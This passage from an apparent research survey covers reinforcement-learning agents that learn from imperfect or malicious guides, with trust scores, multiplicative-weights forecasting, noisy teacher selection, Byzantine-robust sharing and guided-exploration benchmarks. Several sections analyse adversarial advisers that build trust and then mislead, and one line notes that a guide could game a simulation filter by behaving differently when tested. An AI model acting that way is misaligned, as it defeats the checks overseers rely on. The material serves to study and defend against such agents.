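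These scores also depend on how good the learner's situation already was when it received the advice. Suppose a robot close to the source, in a state worth 0.90, follows a bad suggestion and ends up in a state worth 0.85. Another time, far from the source, it follows a good suggestion from a state worth 0.30 to one worth 0.33. If we ignore discounting, the bad adviser scores 0.85 and the good one 0.33. Derstroff and colleagues therefore also test a version that subtracts the value the learner expected its own action to bring. If the robot expected its own action to leave it at about the same value, the scores become −0.05 and +0.03, so the good adviser now scores higher.

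### Malicious peers and honest novices

Derstroff and colleagues tested malicious advice in a grid world where an agent starts in the middle and has to reach a goal somewhere on the border. One peer always suggested moving away from the goal. The reward comes only at the goal, so a step in the wrong direction earns the same immediate reward as a step in the right one. The learner can detect the difference only through the Q term in the trust formula, and only after it has found the goal often enough to learn which squares are valuable. The learners still came to ignore the malicious peer, and they did better than agents that trained alone.

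A second test put two learners together with an expert and an untrained novice, neither of which learned further. The learners soon avoided the novice and mostly followed the expert. Once one learner overtook the expert, they switched to following the better learner.

Honest peers that started out just as weak, but kept learning, had a different effect. The groups in the main experiments consisted entirely of beginners. The table gives the average reward over training for agents that chose advice by trust, agents that chose at random among all suggestions, and agents that trained alone:

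| Task | Chosen by trust | Chosen at random | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 21 by 21 | 72 | 68 | 46 |
| Grid world, 27 by 27 | 58 | 69 | 32 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,014 | 9,129 | 9,270 |
| Walker2d | 2,160 | 1,970 | 1,558 |
| Ant | 2,459 | 2,109 | 2,694 |
| Hopper | 2,123 | 2,483 | 2,059 |

The last four tasks involve simulated robots that learn to move. In three of the six tasks, choosing at random did better than choosing by trust, though many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In both grid worlds, the agents gained a lot from sharing suggestions but little or nothing from knowing whom to trust. A likely reason is that suggestions from several different policies make exploration more varied.

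Weak peers were therefore useful as long as they were honest and kept improving. But the trust mechanism has no information about intent. It treated the untrained novice much like the malicious peer because both gave advice that led to poor results.

The agents in these experiments never acted in the same environment or shared a reward. They also used off-policy algorithms, which don't need the corrections that PPO requires.

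### How much bad advice remains

Derstroff and colleagues turn the scores into choices by Boltzmann sampling. If v is a guide's trust value, its chance of selection is

exp(v / τ) / (sum of exp(v / τ) over all guides)

The temperature τ sets how much the differences in trust matter. Take two guides with trust values of 0.8 and 0.2. The better guide's advantage is a factor of exp(0.6/τ). Suppose also that the source lies 20 steps to the east, that the better guide always suggests east, and that the worse one always suggests west:

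| Temperature | Odds for the better guide | Advice from the worse guide | Steps to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 35% | about 69 |
| 0.1 | 403 to 1 | 0.25% | about 20 |

At a temperature of 1, the learner still takes more than a third of its advice from a guide it already rates as much worse. Bad guides supply a larger share when there are more of them. With one guide rated 0.8 and nine rated 0.2, the bad guides supply 83% of the advice at a temperature of 1, and the robot moves away from the source on average. At a temperature of 0.1, they supply about 2%.

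The drawback of a low temperature is that early mistakes last longer. Suppose a guide that should score 0.8 gets a score of 0 after an unlucky start, while a mediocre guide has a correct score of 0.6. At a temperature of 0.1, the learner picks the better guide about once in 400 choices. If it chooses at every step, it will soon correct the error. If it chooses one guide per guided episode, and only a tenth of episodes are guided, it will try the better guide about once in 4,000 episodes.

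The usual compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *Peer Learning* multiplies the temperature by exp(−λ) in each epoch, so with λ = 0.01 it takes 230 epochs to fall from 1 to 0.1. The right range also depends on the size of the rewards. If all rewards were ten times larger, the trust values would be 8 and 2, and a temperature of 1 would give the odds that 0.1 gives above. Derstroff and colleagues avoid this problem when they combine their three measures by first scaling each one to between −1 and +1.

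Boltzmann sampling also ignores how much evidence supports a score. A guide with one bad result is as likely to be chosen as a guide with a thousand, if their scores are the same. The Bayesian rule of Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead favours the source that is expected to teach the learner more.

### A controller that learns from the true reward

An agent can also learn a policy for choosing its guide, rather than relying on trust scores calculated separately from the learning algorithm. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) does this for shaped rewards. Each agent trains one policy on the true reward and one on each additional reward that the designer supplies. A controller picks one of these policies at every step, and all of them learn from the resulting experience. The controller learns only from the true reward, so a badly designed extra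 reward can affect what the agents experience but not the controller's objective.

The researchers tested this in a StarCraft battle with three marines, where the true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The extra reward counted only damage to the enemy and gave the marines no reason to stay alive. Agents trained on the extra reward alone, or on the sum of the two rewards, won about half their battles. The true reward alone was too sparse for agents to learn a good policy. With the controller, the team won almost every battle. One earlier method with two policies per agent did about as well.

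The biased policy in this test was still a useful guide because it won half the time, which gave the controller plenty of wins to learn from. A random or misleading guide would produce hardly any wins, leaving the controller with the same sparse reward as an unguided agent. The controller could still choose the policy trained on the true reward, but its rewards would not favor that choice until that policy started winning. Yang and colleagues trained all the policies themselves, so they did not test models from outside.

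### Testing each suggestion in simulation

A training program with a simulator can test a guide's suggestion before the learner uses it. *Interactive Distillation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Altundas and Gombolay, 2026) does this with HINT, a method in which a team learns by imitating a central teacher. The students act in the environment, and at each step the program queries the teacher for the action it would have taken. The program then simulates the teacher from that action to the end of the episode, and adds the suggestion to the training data only if the simulated episode succeeds.

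The filter is there because students get into situations that a skilled teacher never encountered in its own training, where its advice can be poor. Cho and colleagues found that students and teachers visited increasingly different states as the tasks became more complex and the teams larger. HINT therefore also retrains the teacher. The students start an episode, and the teacher takes over at a random point and learns from the whole episode how to recover from their mistakes.

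In simulated firefighting and combat tasks, HINT's success rates were 60% to 165% higher than those of the comparison methods. These gains reflect the whole method, including a strong teacher that plans at two levels, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. The teacher was also not malicious.

The filter should work well against bad guides in simple cases. A guide that always suggests the opposite of the right direction never passes, and a random guide passes only when it happens to reach the goal. But the simulation tests a suggestion together with everything the guide does afterwards. If the source is 20 steps to the east, a guide can suggest west once, then drive east and arrive after 22 steps. The bad suggestion passes because the episode succeeds. A designer could make the filter stricter by comparing the simulated episode's length with that of an alternative, but a guide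 could still game the filter by behaving differently when it is being tested.

The filter also needs a lot of computation. In a 100-step episode with a query at every step, the simulations can total about 5,000 steps, 50 times the length of the episode.

### Judging guides by a joint reward

In most of the tests above, each agent had its own reward or each side had only one learner. In a cooperative team, the joint reward makes it harder to see what a guide contributed.

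Suppose a robot finds the source in 60% of episodes with a good guide and in 20% with a bad one, while its two teammates each find it half the time, independently. If the robot were rewarded for its own success, the difference between the guides would be 40 percentage points. But the team succeeds in 90% of episodes with the good guide and in 80% with the bad one, a difference of only 10 points, because the teammates usually find the source anyway.

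A simple standard is to require the difference to be at least twice its standard error. This takes about 10 episodes with each guide using individual rewards, and about 100 using the joint reward.

The designer can tell the guides apart in far fewer episodes by letting one guide control the whole team for an entire episode. The team succeeds in about 94% of episodes when all three robots follow the good guide and 49% when they follow the bad one, so about six episodes with each guide are enough. The results also don't depend on how well the learners are doing at the time. The version of Multi-Expert Demonstration Cloning that picks one guide per episode already produces these results, but doesn't use them to change each guide's chance of being picked. The acceptance threshold would make the comparison somewhat less clear, because the robots would reject some of the suggestions.

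Trying out the guides takes few episodes compared with a full training run. At an expert rate of 0.1, trying five guides for 100 episodes each takes 5,000 episodes, while the search team trains for at least 200,000. Guides of similar quality are much harder to rank. If the team succeeds 90% of the time with one guide and 88% with another, meeting the same standard takes almost 2,000 episodes with each. Choosing the worse one would do little harm, though.

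## Malicious guides that build trust before they mislead

A guide's past results justify trusting it only if they predict its future advice. They usually do for a random guide or a semi-expert, because its policy stays fixed. A strategic guide gives good advice to gain influence and misleads later, so its maker controls its record. This makes learned trust values, such as those of Derstroff and colleagues, and reputation scores from earlier users less reliable.

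If a learner follows a guide as long as at least half of its guided episodes have succeeded, a guide that gives good advice for 1,000 episodes can then mislead the learner for another 1,000 before the learner drops it. A score that gives recent episodes more weight shortens this period, but the guide can still mislead at regular intervals. If each new result makes up a tenth of the score, a perfect score of 1 falls below 0.5 after seven failures in a row. But if the guide misleads only in every third episode, the score never falls below 0.63, so the learner keeps following it.

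Choosing a guide quickly is also risky. *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach for Online Expert Selection in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) judges its controller partly by how soon it starts to follow the expert whose advice earns the most reward. The sooner a controller commits to a guide, the sooner a strategic guide can stop giving honest advice and start to mislead it.

### Two experts and a forecaster

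Researchers have calculated what this behaviour can cost in a simpler problem called prediction with expert advice. In each round, two experts predict an outcome that is either 0 or 1. A forecaster combines their predictions and then sees the true outcome. Under the multiplicative weights rule, each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the forecaster multiplies that weight by a fixed factor β, between 0 and 1, after each error. The forecast is the weighted average

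forecast = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and x₁ and x₂ the predictions. The loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If two experts with equal weights disagree, for example, the forecast is 0.5 and so is the loss.

In the following run, β is 0.5, so an expert's weight halves after each of its errors. One expert is honest but sometimes wrong. The other knows every outcome in advance, and it lies when the two weights are equal and tells the truth when its own weight is half the honest expert's.

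| Round | Malicious expert's share of the weight | Malicious expert | Honest expert | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Wrong | Right | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | Right | Right | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | Right | Wrong | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1/2 | Wrong | Right | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1/3 | Right | Right | 0 |
| 6 | 1/3 | Right | Wrong | 0.67 |

After six rounds, each expert has made two errors and has a weight of 0.25. The forecaster has lost 2.33, compared with 2 if it had followed only the honest expert. The malicious expert made its errors when its weight was high, and its weight was too low to help much when it corrected the honest expert.

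An expert that lied in all six rounds would have done more damage, with a total loss of 3.14, but its weight would soon be close to zero. However long the game lasts, constant lying adds less than 1.27 in total to the honest expert's own losses, while the plan in the table keeps adding a little. If the honest expert is right two times in three, the plan does more damage on average than constant lying from about the 27th round.

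### What a malicious expert can cost

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies this game with an honest expert that is right with probability μ, independently in each round. The malicious expert knows μ, the forecaster's rule and every true outcome. If it must fix its whole sequence of lies and truths in advance, lying in every round is nearly optimal, and the forecaster's long-run loss per round is 1 − μ.

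They conclude that the rule is not very robust, because a naive attacker does almost as much harm as the best attacker of this kind. However, 1 − μ is also the honest expert's error rate, so an attacker that commits in advance does almost no lasting harm.

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, let the malicious expert decide in each round, knowing everything that has happened so far. They prove that, with equal starting weights and the best possible strategy, the long-run loss per round is above 1 − μ but at most 1 − μ². The lower bound comes from the plan in the table, which costs

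1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − ρ′)

per round. Here ρ is the malicious expert's share of the weight when it lies, and ρ′ is its share after the forecaster has penalized it. With halving, these are 1/2 and 1/3:

| Honest expert's accuracy, μ | Honest expert alone | Plan in the table | Upper limit for any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.19 |

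The malicious expert's best strategy causes a long-run loss between the values in the last two columns. Since 1 − μ² equals (1 − μ)(1 + μ), the malicious expert can never quite double the long-run loss. Under the plan in the table, it predicts correctly in a fraction μ of the rounds, the same accuracy as the honest expert, so a forecaster that only counts errors can't tell them apart, however many rounds it observes.

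The best adaptive strategy has no simple formula, but Etesami and colleagues show how to compute it efficiently. In their simulations, it always caused the forecaster larger losses than the best strategy fixed in advance, and the gap grew with the number of rounds. They also tested one malicious expert against four honest ones that were each right half the time. The losses were very close to those with a single honest expert of the same accuracy and four times the malicious expert's starting weight. They were less close when the four honest experts had different accuracies.

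The malicious expert, like a misleading guide, needs skill to do harm. Etesami and colleagues prove that if it knows nothing about the outcomes, its best strategy is to guess at random.

### Reducing the penalty over time

A milder penalty reduces the damage from the plan in the table, but it makes the forecaster slower to discount a constant liar. With an honest expert that is right 80% of the time, raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts what the plan adds per round from about 0.027 to about 0.004, but raises the most a constant liar can add in total from 1.26 to 6.8.

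Bayraktar and colleagues avoid having to choose by reducing the penalty over time. In round t, their adaptive rule multiplies the weight of an expert that is wrong by

exp(−√(8 ln 2 / t))

This factor is about 0.09 in the first round, 0.79 in the 100th and 0.98 in the 10,000th. Early errors therefore remove most of an expert's influence, while no single later round changes the weights much. A malicious expert can no longer regain a large share of the weight by telling the truth a few times.

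The proof relies on a known bound for this rule. For every possible sequence of predictions and outcomes, the forecaster's total loss over N rounds exceeds that of the better expert by at most

2√((N/2) ln 2) + √((ln 2)/8)

The honest expert's expected loss is (1 − μ)N, so this also limits the damage from an expert that adapts its lies to the forecaster's weights. The forecaster loses at most about 118 more than the honest expert over 10,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. This per-round excess falls towards zero as the game goes on, leaving a long-run loss of 1 − μ per round. A malicious expert can always cause at least that much loss by lying every time, so Bayraktar and colleagues call the rule asymptotically optimal.

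The guarantee is weak in a short game. Over 100 rounds, the bound allows 12 excess errors, while an honest expert with 0.9 accuracy makes only about 10 errors.

### Why the guarantees do not carry over to learning teams

The forecaster sees the true outcome in every round, so it can score both experts, even one it gave little weight. A learner sees only the result of the action it took, and in the search task any reward comes at the end of the episode.

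The forecaster's choices also have no effect on the next outcome, whereas a learner's actions determine which states it visits next. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* illustrates the problem with two experts, each of which always recommends its own action. A learner that follows either expert from the start incurs no loss. But once the learner has tried both actions, both experts incur a loss of 1 in every later round. A learner that samples both experts to find out which is better therefore does much worse than one that follows either blindly.

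In the search task, a guide could give correct directions for 95 of 100 steps and still make the episode fail, if its five bad suggestions send the robot into a dead end and leave it too little time to reach the source. The harm depends on which steps the guide lies at, so a count of its errors doesn't measure it.

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* studies environments that react to the learner. Its method gives an expert control for longer and longer periods, so that the learner can see where the expert's advice leads. The paper proves that performance approaches that of the best expert, but its basic bound on the gap shrinks only with the tenth root of time. Halving that bound takes about 1,000 times as many steps, compared with four times as many rounds for the adaptive forecaster. A stronger version of the result reduces the factor to a little over 8. A strategic guide can exploit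 the lengthening periods by being honest in the early, short ones and misleading the learner in the later, long ones.

Some differences from forecasting favour the learner. A correct prediction helps the forecaster for one round, but good advice can improve a learner's policy permanently. A strategic guide therefore has to train the team in order to gain its trust. If the guide starts lying only after the robots are confident of the right moves, an acceptance threshold will reject its lies in those situations. In Multi-Expert Demonstration Cloning, a guide's chance of selection also stays fixed during training, so early honesty doesn't increase its influence in the same run, though it could improve the guide's reputation with the next user.

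Lies told late in training are also dangerous because the theorems concern the average loss over a long game, while a team's designer cares about the final policy. A guide that is honest for 95% of the run can have a low average loss and still damage that policy shortly before training ends. More generally, *Poisoning Attack for Inter-agent Transfer Learning* (Cheng and Li, 2021) showed that poisoned advice can significantly harm a student agent.

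### Adding noise to the choice of teacher

One defence against a guide that can manipulate its record is to make the choice of guide depend less on that record. *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (2020) does this for agents that advise one another while they learn. The same group later published differential advising, Ye and colleagues' method for sharing action values.

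Each student chooses its teachers according to the rewards associated with their earlier advice. Before it chooses, the method adds random noise to those rewards. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes small values more likely than large ones. Its typical size is

Δ / ε

Here Δ is the most the result can change when one record changes, and ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means more noise.

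The technique comes from differential privacy, which normally protects people whose data are in a database. It guarantees that changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most exp(ε). When a student chooses a teacher this way, one false record can raise a malicious agent's chance of being chosen by a factor of at most 2.7 if ε is 1, or 1.1 if ε is 0.1. This limit holds even if the student doesn't know which agent is malicious.

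The guarantee also limits how much the student can learn from an accurate record. Suppose an honest teacher has a reward of 0.8, Δ is 1, and the student picks the teacher with the higher reward after adding noise. The malicious teacher's chance of being chosen is then:

| Malicious teacher's record | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, after bad advice throughout | 0% | 0.5% | 36% |
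| 1.0, after good advice to gain trust | 100% | 86% | 55% |

Noise helps against a teacher that has built up a good record, but it gives an obviously bad teacher more influence. The protection also weakens if a teacher can manipulate many records. If every episode counts as a separate record, 20 episodes can change a teacher's chance of being chosen by a factor of up to exp(20ε), which is about 7.4 even when ε is 0.1.

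Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *More Than Privacy*, a survey by the same group, describe the selection step with a related technique called the exponential mechanism. It chooses each teacher with a probability proportional to

exp(ε × score / (2Δ))

This is Boltzmann sampling with a temperature of 2Δ/ε, so in this form the defence means choosing guides at a higher temperature. Differential privacy adds a guaranteed limit on how far a record can shift the choice.

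Each request for advice also uses up some of the privacy budget, and the agents stop asking when none is left. With a total budget of 10 and 0.1 per request, an agent can ask 100 times. This cap limits a malicious agent's total influence, much as a low expert rate does.

According to Zhu and colleagues, agents using this method earned more reward, learned faster and communicated less than agents that broadcast their requests to all neighbours. In the survey's example, the malicious agent always gives false advice. The table suggests that in this case most of the protection comes from choosing teachers by their record, and that the noise reduces that protection. The survey also lists as a drawback that the method can't identify malicious agents, so they remain available as teachers throughout training.

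### Limiting the weight of shared experience

Hossain, La and colleagues (2023) argue in *BRNES* (Byzantine Robust Neighbor Experience Sharing) that this defence fails against a strategic attacker, and that such an attacker can even exploit the privacy noise. In computer science, a Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way, including lying.

The agents in BRNES use Q-learning and share their estimated returns for all actions in a given state. An agent proceeds as follows:

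1. **Decide whether to ask.** It checks how often it has visited the state and how much of its budget for requests is left.
2. **Choose whom to ask.** It asks only agents within a certain distance. This zone is larger on a large grid and smaller when there are many agents.
3. **Average.** For each action, it takes the mean of the values it receives.
4. **Combine.** It replaces its own estimate with 0.85 times that estimate plus 0.15 times the mean.
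5. **Act and learn.** It chooses an action, observes the reward and makes an ordinary Q-learning update with a learning rate of 0.1.

Hossain and colleagues describe the first step as an agent asking for advice when it knows little about a state. With their settings, though, an agent asks only after about 100 visits to the state. By then it has its own estimates, which should limit early damage, but it has also gone without advice when good advice would have helped most.

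In BRNES, agents start each episode in random positions and the zone moves with them, so the same dishonest neighbour is unlikely to advise the same agent repeatedly. BRNES also keeps no record of who gave good advice. A strategic guide therefore gains nothing by being honest first, but an agent that has lied repeatedly still has as much influence as any other.

The weight of 0.85 gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose an action is really worth 2 and the neighbours' average is always 10. If the agent gets this advice and takes the action at every visit, the fourth step moves its estimate 15% of the way towards 10, and the fifth moves it only 10% of the way towards 2. The estimate settles at about 6.6, closer to the false value than to the true one. If the agent never takes the action, the estimate goes all the way to 10. In practice, the changing zone, the honest neighbours and the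 limited budget should reduce this effect. But the average does not limit the size of a single false value, and this same weakness makes plain weight averaging easy to attack.

Honest advisers also disguise their values before sending them, so that a dishonest agent can't reconstruct what they have learned. This protects the adviser's privacy but doesn't defend against bad advice. With four actions and the paper's privacy budget of 1, the formula leaves each value unchanged only 30% of the time and otherwise substitutes the value of one of the other three actions. A random draw would pick the right value 25% of the time, so the advice contains little information about which action is best, though it can still show roughly how valuable the state is.

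### Tests with up to 40% attackers

Hossain and colleagues tested the method on grids where agents have to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. They compared it with AdhocTD, an earlier advising method without protection against false advice, and with the differential advising of Ye and colleagues. The table gives the average total learning time in seconds:

| Grid and number of agents | Attackers | AdhocTD | Differential advising | BRNES |
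|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5, 5 agents | None | 91 | 700 | 552 |
| 5 by 5, 5 agents | 40% | 4,170 | 970 | 754 |
| 10 by 10, 10 agents | None | 750 | 1,033 | 1,189 |
| 10 by 10, 10 agents | 40% | 15,640 | 2,660 | 1,878 |
| 30 by 30, 20 agents | None | 45,488 | 71,479 | 61,694 |
| 30 by 30, 20 agents | 40% | 245,426 | 146,296 | 103,787 |

With 40% attackers, BRNES was 2.4 to 8.3 times as fast as AdhocTD and 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as differential advising, but the attackers slowed it down by 37% to 68%. Differential advising was not designed as a defence, and the comparison did not include the same group's method for avoiding malicious agents. The experiments did not test the zone, the weighting and the late start of advice separately, so it is unclear which helped most.

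### How many bad guides each defence can withstand

The adaptive forecaster needs only one honest expert because it compares every expert with the true outcome. The bound on its excess loss grows slowly with the number of experts. With nine malicious experts and one honest one, the bound is about 1.8 times as large as with two experts.

Defences that compare participants with one another need an honest majority, and often more. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) proves that cooperating agents can do better than agents working alone if each has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, where f is an upper limit on the number of bad agents. An agent therefore needs ten neighbours to withstand three bad agents. The designer also has to know f in advance, which is difficult if strangers supply the guides. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022)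 achieves near-optimal regret when a given fraction of the agents is Byzantine, using a robust estimate of the mean in place of a plain average.

Two recent papers prove results for full multi-agent learning, but only for attacks on the links between agents. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) proves that the agents' estimates converge to the optimal values despite such attacks. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that agents agree on their critics and on their estimates of the team's average reward. Neither guarantee covers a pretrained guide that sends bad advice over a secure link.

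Noisy selection and BRNES don't require a limit on the number of bad guides, but they protect less well as that number grows. A lot of noise, like a high temperature in Boltzmann sampling, lets bad teachers supply most of the advice if there are enough of them. In BRNES, having more malicious neighbours gives them a larger share of each average. The tests included at most 40% malicious neighbours, so they don't show what happens when most neighbours are malicious.

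### What protection costs when every guide is honest

The adaptive forecaster loses nothing on average if its experts are honest and equally accurate, because any weighted average of their predictions has the same expected loss. Noisy selection hurts performance whenever honest teachers differ in skill. In the example with rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, a student with an ε of 1 would follow the weaker teacher 36% of the time even if both teachers were honest.

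Without attackers, BRNES took 36% longer than AdhocTD on the largest grid, 58% longer on the middle one and six times as long on the smallest. Hossain and colleagues attribute the extra time to the privacy noise and the computation needed to choose neighbours and combine their values. An agent that doesn't need to hide its values could leave out the noise, which might avoid much of the extra time.

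Although BRNES is slower when nobody attacks, it can be the better choice even if attacks are fairly unlikely. Suppose that either nobody attacks or 40% of the agents do. Based on the times in the table, BRNES is faster on average than AdhocTD if the chance of an attack is above about 12% on the smallest grid, 3% on the middle one and 10% on the largest. But the experiments had no unguided baseline, so agents under attack might have learned even faster by ignoring all advice.

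## Comparison with single-agent teachers and with demonstrations

Most research on imperfect guides concerns a single learner. The effect of a guide is easier to isolate in this setting because the learner has its own reward and no teammates that change while it trains. Some of the results also apply to teams, but teams can fail in additional ways.

### When a student can outgrow bad teachers

*Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* gives conditions under which advice helps or hurts. Its student combines several teachers into one by majority vote in each state. In each training round, the student follows the combined teacher for a share β of the time and its own policy otherwise. It then updates its estimate of how the environment works from everything it has seen, and computes a new policy. β shrinks from round to round.

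The analysis uses the regret ratio ρ, which is the teacher's regret, or lost reward, divided by the regret of the same student learning alone. With advice, the upper bound on the student's regret is the bound for learning alone multiplied by

1 − β + ρβ

With β at 0.1, an optimal teacher, which has a ρ of 0, lowers the bound by 10%, and a teacher with a ρ of 5 raises it by 40%. The bound doesn't change when ρ is 1.

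The formula is of limited use because β is the smallest share in any round. In the paper's experiments the share halves each round for ten rounds, so β is about 0.001 and even a perfect teacher improves the bound by only 0.1%. If the teacher's ρ is above 1, using the smallest share also understates the possible damage. A safe bound would have to use the largest share, which was 0.5, and a ρ of 5 would then triple the regret.

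The ratio also changes during training. A fixed, suboptimal teacher loses about the same amount at every step, while a student that keeps learning loses less over time. Suppose the teacher loses 0.1 per step and the student alone would lose 10√T over T steps. After 10,000 steps both have lost 1,000, so ρ is 1. After a million steps the teacher has lost 100,000 and the student 10,000, so ρ is 10. Every fixed, imperfect teacher therefore becomes a bad one if training lasts long enough. The student can reach optimal behaviour only because the teacher's share shrinks.

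The theorem also assumes an environment without traps, meaning that the student can always get back to the states that matter, wherever the teacher has led it. The search task satisfies this because each episode starts afresh. But the theorem also assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, which is not true when teammates are learning.

The experiments used a combination lock, a grid with four rooms and a block-moving puzzle, with ten teachers in each. Some teachers were optimal, some were random, and some always suggested the action with the lowest estimated return. Students with optimal teachers matched the optimal policy from the start. Random and worst-action teachers made students do worse than a student without advice, but the students still learned to act optimally. The teachers controlled about a tenth of the steps, about the same share as in the tests by Alagha and colleagues.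 An earlier method that can only choose among its teachers' policies learned nothing from poor teachers.

### The condition for negative transfer

The paper defines negative transfer as a regret ratio above 1, and derives a test for it from the returns on the guide's old task and the learner's new one:

(guide's return on the old task − guide's return on the new task) > (guide's return on the old task − learner's return on the new task)

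The guide's return on the old task appears on both sides and cancels, so negative transfer occurs if the guide earns less on the new task than the learner would earn alone over the same number of steps.

Suppose a semi-expert finds the source in 90% of episodes in its old area and 50% in the new one. The condition predicts negative transfer if an unguided team would average 60% over a long training run, but a benefit if the run is short and the team would average only 20%. Checking the condition requires running the guide on the new task, which usually takes a lot of resources, according to the paper.

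The condition is based only on the reward that a guide collects, not on what the learner can discover with the guide's help. A guide that earns no reward may still lead the learner to a place from which the learner can find the reward itself.

### A guide that reaches the right places

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a guide controls the first part of each episode and the learner finishes it. At first the learner only has to learn the last few steps. As results improve, it takes over earlier, until it controls the whole episode.

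Their theory requires the guide to visit the states that an optimal policy visits, but its actions there can be arbitrarily bad. For every such state and every time step,

(how often the optimal policy is there) / (how often the guide is there) ≤ C

If an optimal robot is at a corridor entrance at step 10 in 80% of episodes and the guide is there in 8%, the ratio is 10. The bound on the learner's remaining error grows in proportion to C and shrinks with the square root of the amount of training, so if C is ten times as large, you need a hundred times as much training to get the same bound.

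A combination lock shows why such a guide can matter. At each of 20 steps, one of two actions keeps the agent on the path, and the only reward comes at the end. An agent that tries actions at random needs about a million attempts to get the reward once. A guide that picks the right action 90% of the time is still on the path at the last step in 13.5% of episodes, which gives a C of about 7.4. The learner can then find the last action, then the one before it, and so on.

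Bad guides break the assumptions in different ways:

| Guide | Earns at least as much as the unguided learner? | Visits the good states? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Only at the very start | Rarely; in the lock, C is about 524,000 |
| Constant-action | Usually not | Only those along one line, so usually no finite C exists |
| Misleading, always the opposite direction | No | No, and no finite C exists |
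| Misleading, right route but wrong last action | No | Yes |

The guide in the last row gets no reward, so it is harmful under the regret analysis once the learner gets any reward. Yet it satisfies the coverage assumption, and a learner that takes over before the last step can benefit from it. Someone designing a guide to do damage would have to keep the learner away from good states, which makes the guide easier to detect in trial episodes.

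Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial guide, such as one that deliberately stands still in a maze, could make learning slower than random exploration. In the search task, if such a guide controlled the first 90 of 100 steps, the robots could not reach a source 20 steps away in the 10 steps left. A fixed performance threshold might then never let the learners take over earlier. The experiments instead compared recent results with the best earlier ones, so learners stuck at zero would probably still take over earlier.

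The tests used weak guides but no harmful ones. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up a particular object, a guide that succeeded 8.4% of the time produced learners that succeeded 52% of the time. The same algorithm reached 15% when it had the guide's training demonstrations in its replay buffer instead of a guide. A guide trained to pick up any object got the right one by chance 5% of the time, and helped almost as much as the first guide. In medium and large mazes, however, learners whose guides had trained on only 1,000 recorded steps never succeeded. Those guides may have been too poor to reach the useful parts of the maze.

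### Five ways to use one controller

Researchers usually test such methods on different tasks with different guides. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, instead compared five methods under the same conditions. The guides were controllers that the learner could query in any state. All learners used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. The methods differ in how the guide takes part:

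- IBRL estimates the return of the guide's action and of the learner's own, and takes the action with the higher estimate. It also uses the guide's action when it updates those estimates.
- The curriculum method is that of Uchendu and colleagues, with the guide's part of each episode shrinking to zero.
- The warm-start method lets the guide act alone for the first part of training and then removes it.
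- Residual SAC always starts from the guide's action and learns a limited correction to add to it.
- EDGE, the researchers' own method, chooses between the two actions at random, and favours the one with the higher cautious estimate.

The four tasks were to fly an aircraft in a circle, control the water levels in four connected tanks, heat a glass furnace and make a simulated cheetah run. Only the aircraft can crash and end the episode early. Training lasted a million steps, with 50 runs per method for the cheetah and 100 for the other tasks. The learners' scores below are averages of the middle half of the runs:

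| Method | Aircraft | Cheetah | Furnace | Four tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 4,766 | 291 | 4,315 | 246 |
| SAC without a guide | −6,099 | 667 | 5,406 | 243.1 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 814 | 5,413 | 239.4 |
| Curriculum | 9,291 | 818 | 5,405 | 239.0 |
| Warm start | 9,651 | 774 | 5,409 | 237.2 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 739 | 5,424 | 250.4 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751 | 5,416 | 242.7 |

Guidance made the largest difference on the aircraft, where learners without it kept crashing, and almost no difference on the furnace. Berthelot and colleagues conclude that no guided method beats the controller in the tank and furnace tasks, and recommend using the controller directly. Their figures roughly support this for the tanks, although Residual SAC did slightly better than the controller. They don't support it for the furnace, where every learner scored about 25% more than the controller.

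### Three failure modes

The first failure affects IBRL and comes from the critic's lack of new data on some of the learner's own actions. Where the guide's action has the higher estimated value, the learner always takes it, so it collects no new experience of its own action there. But the policy improves by using the critic's estimate for the learner's action, and nothing corrects that estimate if it is wrong. Berthelot and colleagues expect this to matter most with very good guides, whose actions have the higher estimate in many states for a long time.

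The evidence from the tank task is weak. Over 50 runs each, IBRL scored 239.7 and SAC without a guide scored 244.0, a difference of less than 2% (p = 0.031). The curriculum and warm-start methods scored just as low, although neither chooses actions this way, so something else may be lowering guided learners' scores on this task. The same test on the furnace found no such effect. A shorter experiment on the aircraft supports the mechanism better. A version of EDGE that always took the action with the higher estimate scored 2,293 after 300,000 steps, compared with 6,109 when it chose with some randomness. IBRL still did well on the aircraft after a million steps, so the blind spot may mainly delay learning there.

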